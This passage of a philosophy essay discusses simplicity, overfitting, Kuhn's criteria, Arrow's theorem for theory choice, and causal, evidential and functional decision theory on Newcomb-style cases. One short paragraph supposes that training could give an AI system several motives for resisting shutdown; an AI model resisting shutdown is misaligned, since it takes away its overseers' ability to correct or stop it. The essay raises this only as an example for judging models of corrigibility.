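None of this requires simple theories to be more probable in advance. In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys did propose giving simpler equations higher prior probabilities, as Sober recounts in *Ockham's Razor* (2026). Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. For example, a straight line is a special case of y = a + bx + cx², with c = 0, so the claim that the true curve is a line cannot be more probable than the claim that it has the general form. Comparing lines only with curves that bend avoids the objection, but then logic does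 not determine which is more probable.

Sober also distinguishes two ways of using simplicity. The razor of silence drops a claim that the data do not require. This is safe, because A is always at least as probable as A and B together. The razor of denial prefers "A and not B" to "A and B", which requires some evidence against B. The distinction causes trouble for definitions. A definition of agency that leaves consciousness out of its sufficient conditions goes beyond the razor of silence, because it counts unconscious systems that meet the other conditions as agents. To apply only the razor of silence, it would have to leave those systems unclassified, which would make its domain smaller.

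### The length of a description

Simplicity can also be measured by description length. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, favours the theory with the shortest total description, counting both the theory and the corrections needed to recover the data from it. Length is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question with two equally likely answers.

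Suppose that people have settled verdicts on 20 yes/no cases. Listing them takes 20 bits. A simple rule that takes 8 bits to state gets 19 of them right. To correct it, we must say which case is the exception, which takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, for a total of 12.3. A patched rule gets all 20 right but takes 15 bits to state, so the simple rule with its exception is shorter. With two exceptions, there would be 190 possible pairs, and naming the right pair would take about 7.6 bits. The simple rule's total would then be 15.6, and the patched rule would narrowly win. (These totals leave out the few bits needed to say how many exceptions there are, which we can make the same for both rules.)

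The result depends on the language. The modified version of causal decision theory from earlier recommends the act with the lowest expected value in any case nobody has yet discussed. Suppose every case offers two acts, and call an act "gest" if it has the higher expected value in a discussed case or the lower expected value in an undiscussed one. In a language with this word, the modified theory is "choose the gest act". Ordinary causal decision theory becomes "choose the gest act in discussed cases and the other act in undiscussed cases", which is longer. "Gest" is adapted from Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue.

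Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another lengthens the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. With millions of data points, that amount hardly matters. But a philosopher may have only a few dozen verdicts, each carrying one bit of information, and a 100-bit translation program would outweigh all of them together.

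Scott De Vito made a similar complaint about Akaike's criterion in 1997. Forster replied that redescribing the hypotheses in grue-like terms doesn't change the number of dimensions in the parameter space. This is an advantage of counting parameters, but Williamson shows that the count is still crude. Georg Cantor proved that a single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers, so a model with ten parameters can be rewritten as a model with one.

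Williamson's other example, which needs no exotic coding, is a sine curve with three parameters for height, frequency and starting point. If its waves are close enough together, it can fit data that show no sign of waves. A cubic, which has four parameters, can fit the same data. Scientists with no reason to expect waves would think it bizarre to choose the sine curve, even though it has fewer parameters. Williamson concludes that the number of parameters is an imperfect sign of something subtler, roughly how easily a theory could have fitted whatever data came along.

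Modern AI casts further doubt on the count. The Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025) observes that extremely complex AI models have begun to outperform simpler ones. Williamson's answer, as the philosopher Daniel Greco reports it in *Biting Bullets*, is roughly that philosophers usually want understanding more than prediction, and a model with trillions of parameters does not provide it. That is reasonable if the goal is to understand knowledge or causation, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a framework's verdict on an untested case is right, because that is a kind of prediction. A better answer is that engineers can check an AI model against large amounts of data kept out of its training, whereas frameworks rarely have to pass such a test.

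### Overfitting in philosophy

Williamson mainly objects to philosophers who complicate a theory to save every intuitive verdict. He thinks many of them treat one persuasive thought experiment as a refutation. Scientists rarely treat a single observation that way, because observations can be mistaken. A community that permanently abandoned a theory after one contrary report would probably abandon a true one eventually.

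His central example is the analysis of knowledge. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the proposal that knowledge is justified true belief. In a familiar case of this kind, someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and justified, but most people deny that it is knowledge. Philosophers proposed more complicated analyses, which met with more complicated counterexamples. They could add a condition with "and" when an analysis let in too much, or an alternative with "or" when it excluded too much. Williamson compares these additions to the extra terms in an overfitted equation. The analyses did not converge and kept failing on new cases.

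This diagnosis requires some of the verdicts to be wrong. Williamson thinks that is almost certain, even if each verdict is probably right. Epistemology alone has scores of standard thought experiments. If there were 60, and the verdict on each had an independent 95% chance of being right, we should expect three errors, and the chance of no errors would be about 5%.

Williamson attributes many of the errors to heuristics, quick and mostly unconscious methods of judgement that everyone uses, so more care would not remove them. His *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2026) describes several. The persistence heuristic ignores small differences. People could hardly manage without it, since nobody can recheck every fact each time something changes slightly. But anyone who applies it one hair at a time will conclude that a man with a full head of hair would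 still not be bald after losing all of it. Another heuristic adds up reasons like weights on a scale, which gives wrong answers when the reasons interact.

Other people's agreement does not rule out such errors. Recent experiments have mostly found that lay people share philosophers' verdicts when the experimenters check that participants understood the story. This shows that the verdicts are repeatable, but they could still be false, just as a repeatable experiment can give false results if its design has a hidden flaw.

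Greco's 2025 review of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, the book that grew out of these arguments, calls Williamson a "paradigmatic bullet biter", someone who keeps a theory and accepts its strange consequences. Williamson accepts, for example, that a single hair separates being bald from not being bald.

In *Biting Bullets*, Greco defends this attitude with an example about belief. Economists and philosophers commonly represent a person's beliefs by a set of possibilities, each with a probability. A hidden roll of a die has six possibilities. If the person learns that the number is prime, only 2, 3 and 5 remain, each with probability 1/3. The model implies which bets the person should accept given these probabilities.

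A real person might not know whether 4 is prime. A theorist can allow for this by doubling the possibilities to twelve, so that each face has one possibility in which its number is prime and one in which it is not. But then learning that the number is prime rules out none of the faces. The theorist has to stipulate how the person's beliefs and bets will change, so the model does not explain those changes. Greco prefers a theory that conflicts with some of the data but explains the rest. One reader replied that a rigid theory can be useless too. For example, a theory on which baldness has an exact boundary that nobody can find does not help anyone decide who is bald.

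### When it is fair to discard a verdict

Bullet biting can also protect a false theory. A commenter on Brian Leiter's blog post *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025) objects that Williamson relabels robust patterns of judgement as mistakes. The commenter argues that we can normally recognise misuse of a word as a departure from competent use, and that a theory of language ought to explain the patterns competent speakers follow consistently. The commenter is less sure that this holds in metaphysics, where it is harder to find judges who have no stake in the answer.

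Being able to discard verdicts is itself a degree of freedom. There are 1,140 ways to discard three of 20 verdicts, so specifying which three takes about 10.2 bits. If the 8-bit rule in the earlier example had three exceptions, its total would be 18.2 bits, which is worse than the patched rule and only slightly better than listing the verdicts. So a defender who counts the other side's complications must also count their own exceptions.

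Harvey Lederman has raised a similar suspicion about Williamson's theory of what belief reports mean. The theory may be simple only because Williamson has moved the complexity into the psychological heuristics people use to judge the reports. Williamson agrees that this would be cheating, but replies that people need these heuristics anyway to work out what others are thinking, so his theory does not add them.

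Williamson is stricter about discarding verdicts than his critics suggest, at least when he discusses knowledge. Someone might defend the original analysis by blaming a heuristic for the verdict about the stopped clock. Williamson would require that person to identify the heuristic, find independent evidence that people use it, show how it produces the verdict, and explain why "know" nevertheless refers to justified true belief. He knows of no promising attempt, and he thinks the original analysis already shows signs of overfitting because it joins conditions that have little to do with one another.

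The first three requirements would be a good standard for frameworks in general. A decision theorist who blames a heuristic for an unwelcome judgement about Newcomb's problem should be able to show that the same heuristic affects judgements in other cases. If nobody can do this, it may be better to suspend judgement. Another commenter on Leiter's post imagines a geometer who knows only Euclid's geometry and doubts one of its postulates. She need not accept the theory just because she cannot yet think of a good alternative.

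James McIntyre raises a more basic objection in *Parsimony and Overfitting* (2026). He argues that simplicity helps scientists because complex models fit random noise, but errors in philosophical intuitions typically come from systematic bias, which simplicity does not reduce. Suppose the instrument in the first example had added 0.1 to every reading. The points would lie exactly on y = x + 0.1, and the simplest curve would fit them perfectly but be wrong everywhere. Williamson compares heuristics to a hidden source of systematic error, so the objection applies to his account.

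I think McIntyre is right about biases that affect every case, but simplicity can still expose a bias that affects only a few. If a heuristic goes wrong only over long series of tiny changes, a simple theory fitted to the other verdicts will make the mistakes stand out, as the line did with the bad measurement. But one heuristic might produce the verdicts in all the cases that separate two frameworks. Its errors would then form a regular pattern that a simple framework might fit well.

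### Whether simplicity indicates truth

A theory can predict well without being true, and it is hard to see why its simplicity should be evidence of its truth. In *Sober as a Judge*, Gordon Belot calls this a "ferociously difficult problem" and complains that philosophers are often complacent about it.

Norton argues that simplicity stands in for background facts and is not evidence in its own right. Suppose a bus arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. The hypothesis that it comes at roughly noon fits fairly well, while the hypothesis that it repeats those three times in a cycle fits perfectly. Nearly everyone would choose the first. On Norton's view, they have good reason to do so only because of background knowledge, such as that traffic delays buses unpredictably and that timetables rarely follow three-day cycles. If the bus company did use such a cycle, the more complicated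 hypothesis would be the sensible one.

Norton's *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* also uses this point to argue against Kuhn's description of simplicity as a "value". Communities can choose their values, and two people with different values may have to agree to disagree. But nobody can choose which criteria lead to true theories, because that depends on what the world is like.

Andrew Brenner argues that it would be arbitrary to trust simplicity in science but reject it in metaphysics. If Norton is right, treating the two differently need not be arbitrary. A scientist who prefers a simple law can often point to facts about the instruments or the process that produced the data, and a metaphysician may have nothing comparable. McIntyre reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He says philosophers need a kind of parsimony that does more than protect against noise, and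 he finds only weak support for it in science.

Norton also doubts that there is any universal account of what makes a theory simple. Sober finds that two standards of simplicity conflict in the dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what people see or have only learned how people behave. Chimpanzees beg from trainers who face them, and they learn to reach for food where a person who would take it away can't see. The first hypothesis explains all such experiments with one ability, while the second needs a separate rule for each. But that ability is more complicated than any of the rules, so which hypothesis is simpler depends on whether we count the abilities and rules or measure how complicated each one is.

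Without an agreed measure of simplicity, it is best to ask which background facts would make a framework's simplicity relevant. For example, Williamson notes that people learn common words by hearing them used and then apply them quickly and without reflection, which limits how complicated their meanings can be. This is some reason to prefer a simple definition when the aim is to capture the everyday meaning of "agent", but not when defining a technical term, because specialists can learn a complicated definition and check it clause by clause, as lawyers do.

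It is hard to name any comparable fact for decision theories. For models of corrigibility, the relevant facts are about how engineers build and train AI systems. If training can give a system several separate motives for resisting shutdown, a model that allows for only one will be simpler but will miss the others.

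## What to do when the criteria disagree

A framework can cover more cases than its rival but also have more adjustable parts. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the classic account of such conflicts in science, lists five criteria that scientists share. A good theory is accurate, so its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It is consistent, both with itself and with accepted theories in related fields. It has broad scope, reaching well beyond the facts it was first meant to explain. It is simple, which for Kuhn means that it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem isolated. This is closer to unification than to a count of adjustable parts. Finally, it is fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or to connections they had missed.

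Kuhn thinks these criteria do not settle the choice, partly because they are ambiguous. Copernicus's theory, for example, was simpler than Ptolemy's in one sense, because it needed one circle per planet instead of two to explain the general features of planetary motion, such as the occasional reversals. But predicting a planet's position on a particular night, as professional astronomers did, took about as much labour in either system.

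The criteria also conflict, and no rule determines how much weight each should have. Copernicus's moving earth contradicted the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Even on accuracy alone, each of two theories can be better on different facts. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. Chemists barely tried to do this with the older phlogiston theory, but it could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Kuhn concluded that two scientists with the same evidence could choose different theories without either being irrational.

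Okasha (2011) argues in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that the ambiguity is part of the weighting problem. We can split "simplicity" into "few circles" and "easy calculation", which are both clear enough, and then we only have to decide how much each should count.

### Criteria as voters

Okasha then treats the choice between theories as an election. Each criterion is a voter that ranks the theories from best to worst, with ties allowed, and scientists need a rule that combines these rankings into an overall one. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no such rule can satisfy four modest conditions. For frameworks, the conditions are:

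- The rule produces an overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are (unrestricted domain).
- If A is better than B on every criterion, A comes above B overall (weak Pareto).
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each criterion orders those two, and not on where any other framework comes (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No criterion is so powerful that a framework that does better on it always comes out ahead overall (non-dictatorship).

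The overall ranking must also be free of cycles, which is where majority rule fails. Suppose that three criteria rank three frameworks as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Unification | C | A | B |

A is better than B on breadth and unification, B is better than C on breadth and simplicity, and C is better than A on simplicity and unification. So each framework loses to another by two criteria to one. If we compare two frameworks and then compare the winner with the third, whoever picks the first pair can choose the final winner. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B.

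Scoring by points avoids the cycle but violates a different condition. If a framework gets two points for coming first on a criterion and one for coming second, all three frameworks in the table score three. If someone then discovers a complication in C that moves it to last place on simplicity, A moves up to second and scores four, while B still scores three. A is now ahead of B, although nobody has learned anything new about either.

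A strict empiricist might accept fit to the data as a dictator, always preferring the theory that fits better and using the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha notes that this rule satisfies the other three conditions but encourages overfitting when the data contain errors. The rule also needs an order for applying the tie-breakers. Frameworks that agree on every tested case tie on fit, so that order would almost entirely determine the choice between them. If breadth comes next, for example, the broader framework wins however complicated it is. Arrow's theorem still applies to the remaining criteria if there are at least two of them and at least three frameworks.

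The problem does not arise with only two frameworks, because no cycle is possible and majority rule satisfies all four conditions. Okasha observes that Kuhn's own examples mostly involve two theories, but scientists often have to compare more. Even with two, the result of a majority vote depends on which criteria count as voters. If A is broader and B is simpler and more unified, B wins by two to one. If breadth is split into three narrower criteria that all favour A, A wins by three to two. In a reply to Okasha, *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga (2015) points out that theory choice, unlike an election, has no principled way to determine who the voters are. Philosophers have published many different lists of theoretical virtues.

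Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to combine the criteria and no way to single out one of them, but if the conditions of Arrow's theorem apply, there is no acceptable way at all. Asking only for the best framework, instead of a complete ranking, does not help much, because similar theorems apply if the choices have to meet certain reasonable standards of coherence.

### Scores that carry more information

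Amartya Sen traced Arrow's result to how little information rankings contain. Rankings show that a voter prefers one candidate to another, but not by how much, and they give no way to compare one voter's gain with another's loss. Sen showed that measuring the strength of each voter's preferences does not help unless there is also some way to compare those strengths between voters.

Okasha applies this idea to theories. Bayesians, for example, multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. Suppose that theory A has a prior of 0.6 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.1, while both figures for theory B are 0.3. The products are 0.06 and 0.09, so B scores higher. If B had given the evidence a probability of only 0.15, its product would have been 0.045, and A would have scored higher. In both cases A has the higher prior and B fits the evidence better,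 so a rule that used only these rankings would give the same verdict in both. Akaike's criterion also depends on the actual numbers.

Stegenga objects that such numbers are rarely available. We might say that Lavoisier's oxygen theory was more fruitful than Priestley's phlogiston theory, but it would be meaningless to say that this difference in fruitfulness was larger than the one between Aristotle's and Oresme's theories of motion. Counting parameters works for statistical models, but when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had parameters to count.

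Stegenga adds that where numbers do exist, they depend partly on convention. Statisticians usually measure fit by adding up the squares of a theory's errors, but they could use fourth powers. If one theory misses two measurements by 2 each, and another fits the first measurement exactly but misses the second by 2.5, the second theory fits better by the sum of squares (6.25 against 8), but the first fits better by the sum of fourth powers (32 against about 39).

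Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replies that the choice between measures of fit is separate from whether scores on different criteria are comparable. If each criterion has a meaningful zero and no negative scores, we can compare percentages, even if the criteria don't share a scale. For example, if A scores 10 for scope and 4 for simplicity, and B scores 8 and 6, multiplying the scores gives 40 for A and 48 for B. Measuring scope in units a third of the size would triple both products and leave B ahead. Okasha agrees with Stegenga that many criteria don't have even this kind of scale, so the method works only in some cases.

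Stegenga also complains that the Bayesian example leaves out Kuhn's criteria. If the criteria help to determine the prior probabilities, we need a rule for turning them into probabilities, and Arrow's theorem threatens that rule too. Okasha answers that he meant the example only to show how a method with several criteria can escape the theorem. That is a fair defence of the example, but it does not make priors for frameworks any easier to find.

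Bayesian methods at least reduce the number of criteria we have to weigh against each other. Myrvold's kind of unification and the penalty for adjustable settings both affect the probability that a framework gives to the accepted verdicts, so scoring them separately could count the same advantage twice. We still have to consider breadth separately, because extra verdicts can make a framework more useful but not more probable.

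### Fewer possible rankings

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule has to handle every combination of rankings. Morreau (2013) argues in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* that this assumption is absurd for theories. A voter could have preferred a different candidate, but the general equation for a straight line could not have had more parameters than the one for a parabola. New data can change the ranking by fit but not the ranking by simplicity. Morreau illustrates this with a model that has seven theories and two criteria. An unrestricted rule would have to handle more than two billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 can occur because the model has only 511 possible sets of data.

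Okasha accepts this criticism but notes that a theorem like Arrow's might still hold for the combinations that remain. John Weymark has shown that an acceptable rule exists if there are two criteria, one has a fixed ranking, and neither allows ties. But any such rule lets a single criterion decide the order of at least one pair among any three theories. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* credits James Nguyen with pointing out in 2019 that Morreau's restriction provably avoids Arrow's result.

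Morreau also shows that the impossibility can return if a rule has to be neutral, meaning that it treats two pairs of theories alike whenever the criteria order them alike. If the theories are varied enough, no neutral rule can satisfy both weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. In Morreau's model, twelve theories are enough for this result.

This result matters for frameworks because most of their rankings are fixed. Describing a new case does not change the number of adjustable parts in each of three decision theories. With fit also tied, there may be only one combination of rankings to deal with, and anyone could simply announce an overall order for it. But that order would not help anyone choose between models of corrigibility or definitions of agency. A general rule would have to handle many combinations, and it would seem arbitrary if it treated similar conflicts differently. Morreau allows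 that simplicity may deserve different weight in different fields, such as physics and ecology, but expects similar cases within a field to be treated similarly.

### Shared grades

Even without precise measurements, people can often say that a theory's scope is good or that its simplicity is poor. In *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015) suggest that a scientist should grade every theory on every criterion, using a scale such as "very high", "high", "satisfactory", "just sufficient" and "insufficient". The scientist then converts the grades to the numbers 5 to 1 and chooses the theory with the highest total. This method satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions that apply to grades instead of rankings. For example, the order of two theories depends only on the grades those two receive.

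The method requires a grade to mean the same thing on every criterion, so that "sufficient" simplicity counts for as much as "sufficient" accuracy. Gaertner and Wüthrich think this is possible because scientists judge theories with a project in mind, such as building a more efficient engine, and can ask whether a theory is simple or accurate enough for it. People comparing frameworks could do the same if they first agreed on what the framework was for. Someone who wants to know whether a particular AI system will accept shutdown would probably grade a framework's breadth differently from someone who wants a general theory of rational choice.

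The number of grades can change the result. In an example from Gaertner and Wüthrich, Anna and Peter agree that one theory is better on one criterion and its rival on two. Anna uses three grades, worth 3, 2 and 1. She gives the first theory a 3 and two 1s, and its rival a 1 and two 2s, so they tie at 5. Peter uses two grades, worth 2 and 1. He gives the first theory a 2 and two 1s, and its rival a 1 and two 2s, so the rival wins 5 to 4.

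In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) avoids assigning numbers to the grades. A theory's overall grade is its median, the middle one when its grades are in order. If two theories have the same median, the grades on either side of it break the tie. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this method, called Majority Judgment, for ranking wines and political candidates. One attraction is that a single mistaken grade often leaves the median unchanged, whereas it always changes a total.

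Boyer-Kassem imagines an astronomer around 1600 who grades both Ptolemy and Copernicus "good" for accuracy. Ptolemy gets "good" for consistency and "fair" for simplicity, while Copernicus gets "bad" for consistency and "very good" for simplicity. Both have a median of "good", but Ptolemy wins the tie-break because his other two grades are closer together, which the method treats as greater agreement between the criteria. Copernicus wins if simplicity counts double.

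Grades avoid Arrow's problem but not Kuhn's, because infinitely many rules satisfy Boyer-Kassem's basic conditions. A further condition, which limits the damage from mistaken grades, singles out Majority Judgment, but people still have to supply the weights. Boyer-Kassem presents this as a precise version of Kuhn's view. A useful check is to vary the weights and see whether the winner changes. If the winner changes within the range of weights that reasonable people would accept, the grades have not settled the choice.

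### Dropping a framework that is worse on every criterion

Some choices can be made without weighting the criteria. Suppose we add a framework D to the earlier table, immediately below B on breadth, simplicity and unification. D is broader than C and simpler than A, but there is no reason to prefer it to B. Someone who cares mainly about breadth and someone who cares mainly about simplicity can therefore agree to drop D. A, B and C remain, and still form a cycle. This argument works only because a single framework beats D on every criterion. If A beat D on breadth and C beat it on the other two, some choice of weights might still favour D.

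The weak Pareto condition eliminates a framework only when a rival is better on every criterion. Frameworks that agree on all the tested cases tie on fit, so the condition would never eliminate any of them. We need the slightly stronger principle that we can eliminate a framework if some rival is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Anyone who gives every criterion some weight should accept this principle.

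*Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* uses the same idea to explain how scientists with very different priorities can agree. If one theory is the best on every criterion, they will all choose it. The paper's examples include Newton's physics over Descartes's and Darwin's theory over creationism. Copernicus's theory was not better than Ptolemy's on every criterion, because it conflicted with the accepted physics.

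As the number of criteria grows, it becomes less common for one framework to beat another on all of them. If the rankings were unrelated and had no ties, one of two frameworks would beat the other on all of three criteria a quarter of the time, but on all of six only about 3% of the time. A long list is still useful when people disagree about which criteria matter. They can combine all their proposed criteria and drop any framework that is worse than the same rival on every one, because it would also be worse on every criterion in any shorter list taken from the full one.

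This method rules out some artificial rivals, such as the modified causal decision theory that reverses its advice in cases no one has discussed. The modified theory covers the same cases as the original, but it needs an extra rule and unifies its verdicts less well. Its defender could call it simpler only by adopting a language with a word like "gest".

Eliminating a theory can still be premature, because people may later improve it. Kuhn notes that Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. If nobody had found other reasons to work on it, nobody would have made those improvements. Kuhn also thought that scientists spread the risk of a bad choice when they back different theories. A funding body can do this deliberately by dividing its money between theories it cannot rank, but an individual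 scientist, as Boyer-Kassem observes, usually has to pick one to work on.

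## Decision theories that agree until someone predicts the choice

CDT, EDT and FDT have most of their machinery in common. Each tells an agent to list the possible states of the world, multiply the value of an act's outcome in each state by a probability, and choose the act with the highest total. They differ only in the probability. If u(a, s) is the value of doing act a in state s, and Σ means adding up over all the states, the formulas in Soares and Levinstein's *Cheating Death in Damascus* amount to:

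- EDT: value of a = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)
- CDT: value of a = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)
- FDT: value of a = Σ P(s | do(procedure outputs a)) × u(a, s)

In the first formula, P(s | a) is the probability the agent would give to s on learning that it will perform a. The "do" in the second formula, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act to a by an imagined intervention, updating whatever the act causes, and leaving everything else unchanged.

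FDT intervenes on the output of the decision procedure instead of on the act, so any accurate prediction of that output changes too. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare an agent and a predictor's model of it to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048 on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who imagined one giving a different sum would imagine the other giving it too.

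### Why everyday choices do not separate them

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by Wolfgang Schwarz, describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 if she studies and 5 if she has fun instead. Failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance otherwise. EDT gives studying a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying a value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

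CDT gives the same two numbers if studying causes the whole difference in her chances. In general, CDT and EDT agree when P(s | a) = P(s | do(a)) for every act and state. FDT agrees with them here because nothing else in the example runs or predicts the student's decision procedure, so its output can affect the exam only through whether she studies. Yudkowsky and Soares say that for all three theories to agree, the act must cause everything correlated with it except the decision procedure itself.

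CDT and EDT can disagree even without a predictor. Suppose that stronger students are also more inclined to study, so studying causes only part of its correlation with passing. If this student would have a 70% chance of passing if made to study and a 40% chance if prevented from studying, CDT values studying at −1.7 and not studying at 0.8. EDT still recommends studying if the probability of passing is 90% given that she studies and 20% given that she doesn't. A sensible EDT agent would also consider what she knows about her own ability, which might remove the disagreement.

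### Newcomb's problem

A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses.

For EDT, the choice is evidence about what she did:

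- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing. Under CDT, the choice cannot change the contents of the opaque box. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by 1,000 whatever p is. FDT gives the same numbers as EDT for a different reason. An FDT agent that imagines its procedure outputting "two boxes" also imagines the predictor foreseeing that output and leaving the box empty.

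EDT recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. If she is right with probability q, EDT recommends it whenever 1,000,000q is greater than 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000, which is true when q exceeds 50.05%.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers usually leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. In his textbook, Schwarz gives the standard answer, that one-boxers are rich because the predictor gave them better options. People who fly business class are also richer on average, but buying the ticket doesn't make them rich. Schwarz also imagines a friend who can see inside the opaque box. Whatever she sees, she will advise taking both, and it seems odd to ignore advice that one knows a better-informed friend would give.

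### Cases that divide the theories differently

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, they get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, which pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. EDT and FDT recommend cooperating, because the twin will almost certainly make the same choice.

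EDT and FDT disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth 1,000 and avoiding fatal cancer is worth 1,000,000. If the correlations are as strong as in Newcomb's problem, EDT again values refraining at 990,000 and smoking at 11,000, so it recommends refraining. CDT recommends smoking because it does no harm in this world. FDT also recommends smoking, because the lesion does not run or predict anyone's decision procedure.

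Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice the desire, and once she has, the act gives no further evidence about the lesion. EDT then recommends smoking as well. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so those agents would have no correlation to worry about, and they recommend that philosophers abandon the case.

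Their replacement is called XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house has no termites. EDT therefore recommends paying, because her expected loss is $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she doesn't.

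But paying does not remove any termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 10%. A homeowner who always refuses loses $100,000 on average. One who pays whenever she gets the letter loses $100,000 from termites and another $900 in payments, because she pays in the 90% of cases where the house is clean. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. The tickle defence does not help EDT, since a homeowner who follows EDT would pay even with perfect knowledge of her own desires.

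In Death in Damascus, Death tells a man that they will meet tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo for $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. Death has already predicted where he will be and is never wrong. EDT and FDT recommend staying, because he will die either way and staying saves him $1,000. CDT has trouble because the more he leans toward one option, the better the other looks. If q is the probability that Death will be in Damascus, staying is worth 1,000,000(1 − q) and fleeing is worth 1,000,000q − 1,000. This probability rises as he becomes inclined to stay and falls as he becomes inclined to flee.

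The two are equal at q = 0.5005. The philosopher James Joyce proposes that a CDT agent should deliberate until he reaches this balance, and that either choice is then permissible. Arif Ahmed found a case where this proposal looks worse. Fleeing is now free, survival is worth $1,000, and for $1 the man can buy a random coin whose result Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide gives him a 50% chance of living. Under CDT, that is worth $499 after the price of the coin, while at least one of the two cities is worth $500 or more, so he should refuse the coin and face certain death. One possible defence is that an agent who finds two options tied has to break the tie somehow, and CDT would recommend using the unpredictable coin.

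The last case is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other box on seeing both full. Once the agent sees the million, the choice gives no further evidence about whether it is there, so EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. FDT still recommends one-boxing, because an agent whose procedure outputs two-boxing would usually have found the large box empty.

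| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion, without the tickle defence | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Death in Damascus | no stable choice | stay | stay |
| Transparent boxes, both full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |

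Intuitions about these cases are unreliable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the transparent boxes with a story by Derek Parfit, in which a driver rescues someone dying in the desert only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. The structure is the same, since in both cases the agent already has the benefit and must decide whether to give up $1,000. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. The difference may come from the moral overtones of breaking a promise, or from some other heuristic that responds to how the story is told.

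### Unification and its price

The twin dilemma alone is fairly weak support for defenders' claim that FDT is a single account of decision theory and game theory. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so any consistent theory will connect the two, as CDT and EDT do. FDT's more distinctive achievement is to recommend both one-boxing and smoking by the same rule. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that a rational agent could not consistently do both.

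The rule also covers threats. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer demands $1,000 only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and refusing would cost the victim $1,000,000. Suppose she mistakenly threatens a refuser with probability e. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000,000 × e on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing, even after the demand arrives, if e is below 0.1%. A CDT or EDT agent would pay, though it would have preferred to commit beforehand to refusing.

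Functional decision theory relies on an unfinished account of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. What a procedure outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the procedure outputs one-boxing, then supposing that it outputs two-boxing is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz (2018) points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that it would then follow both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million.

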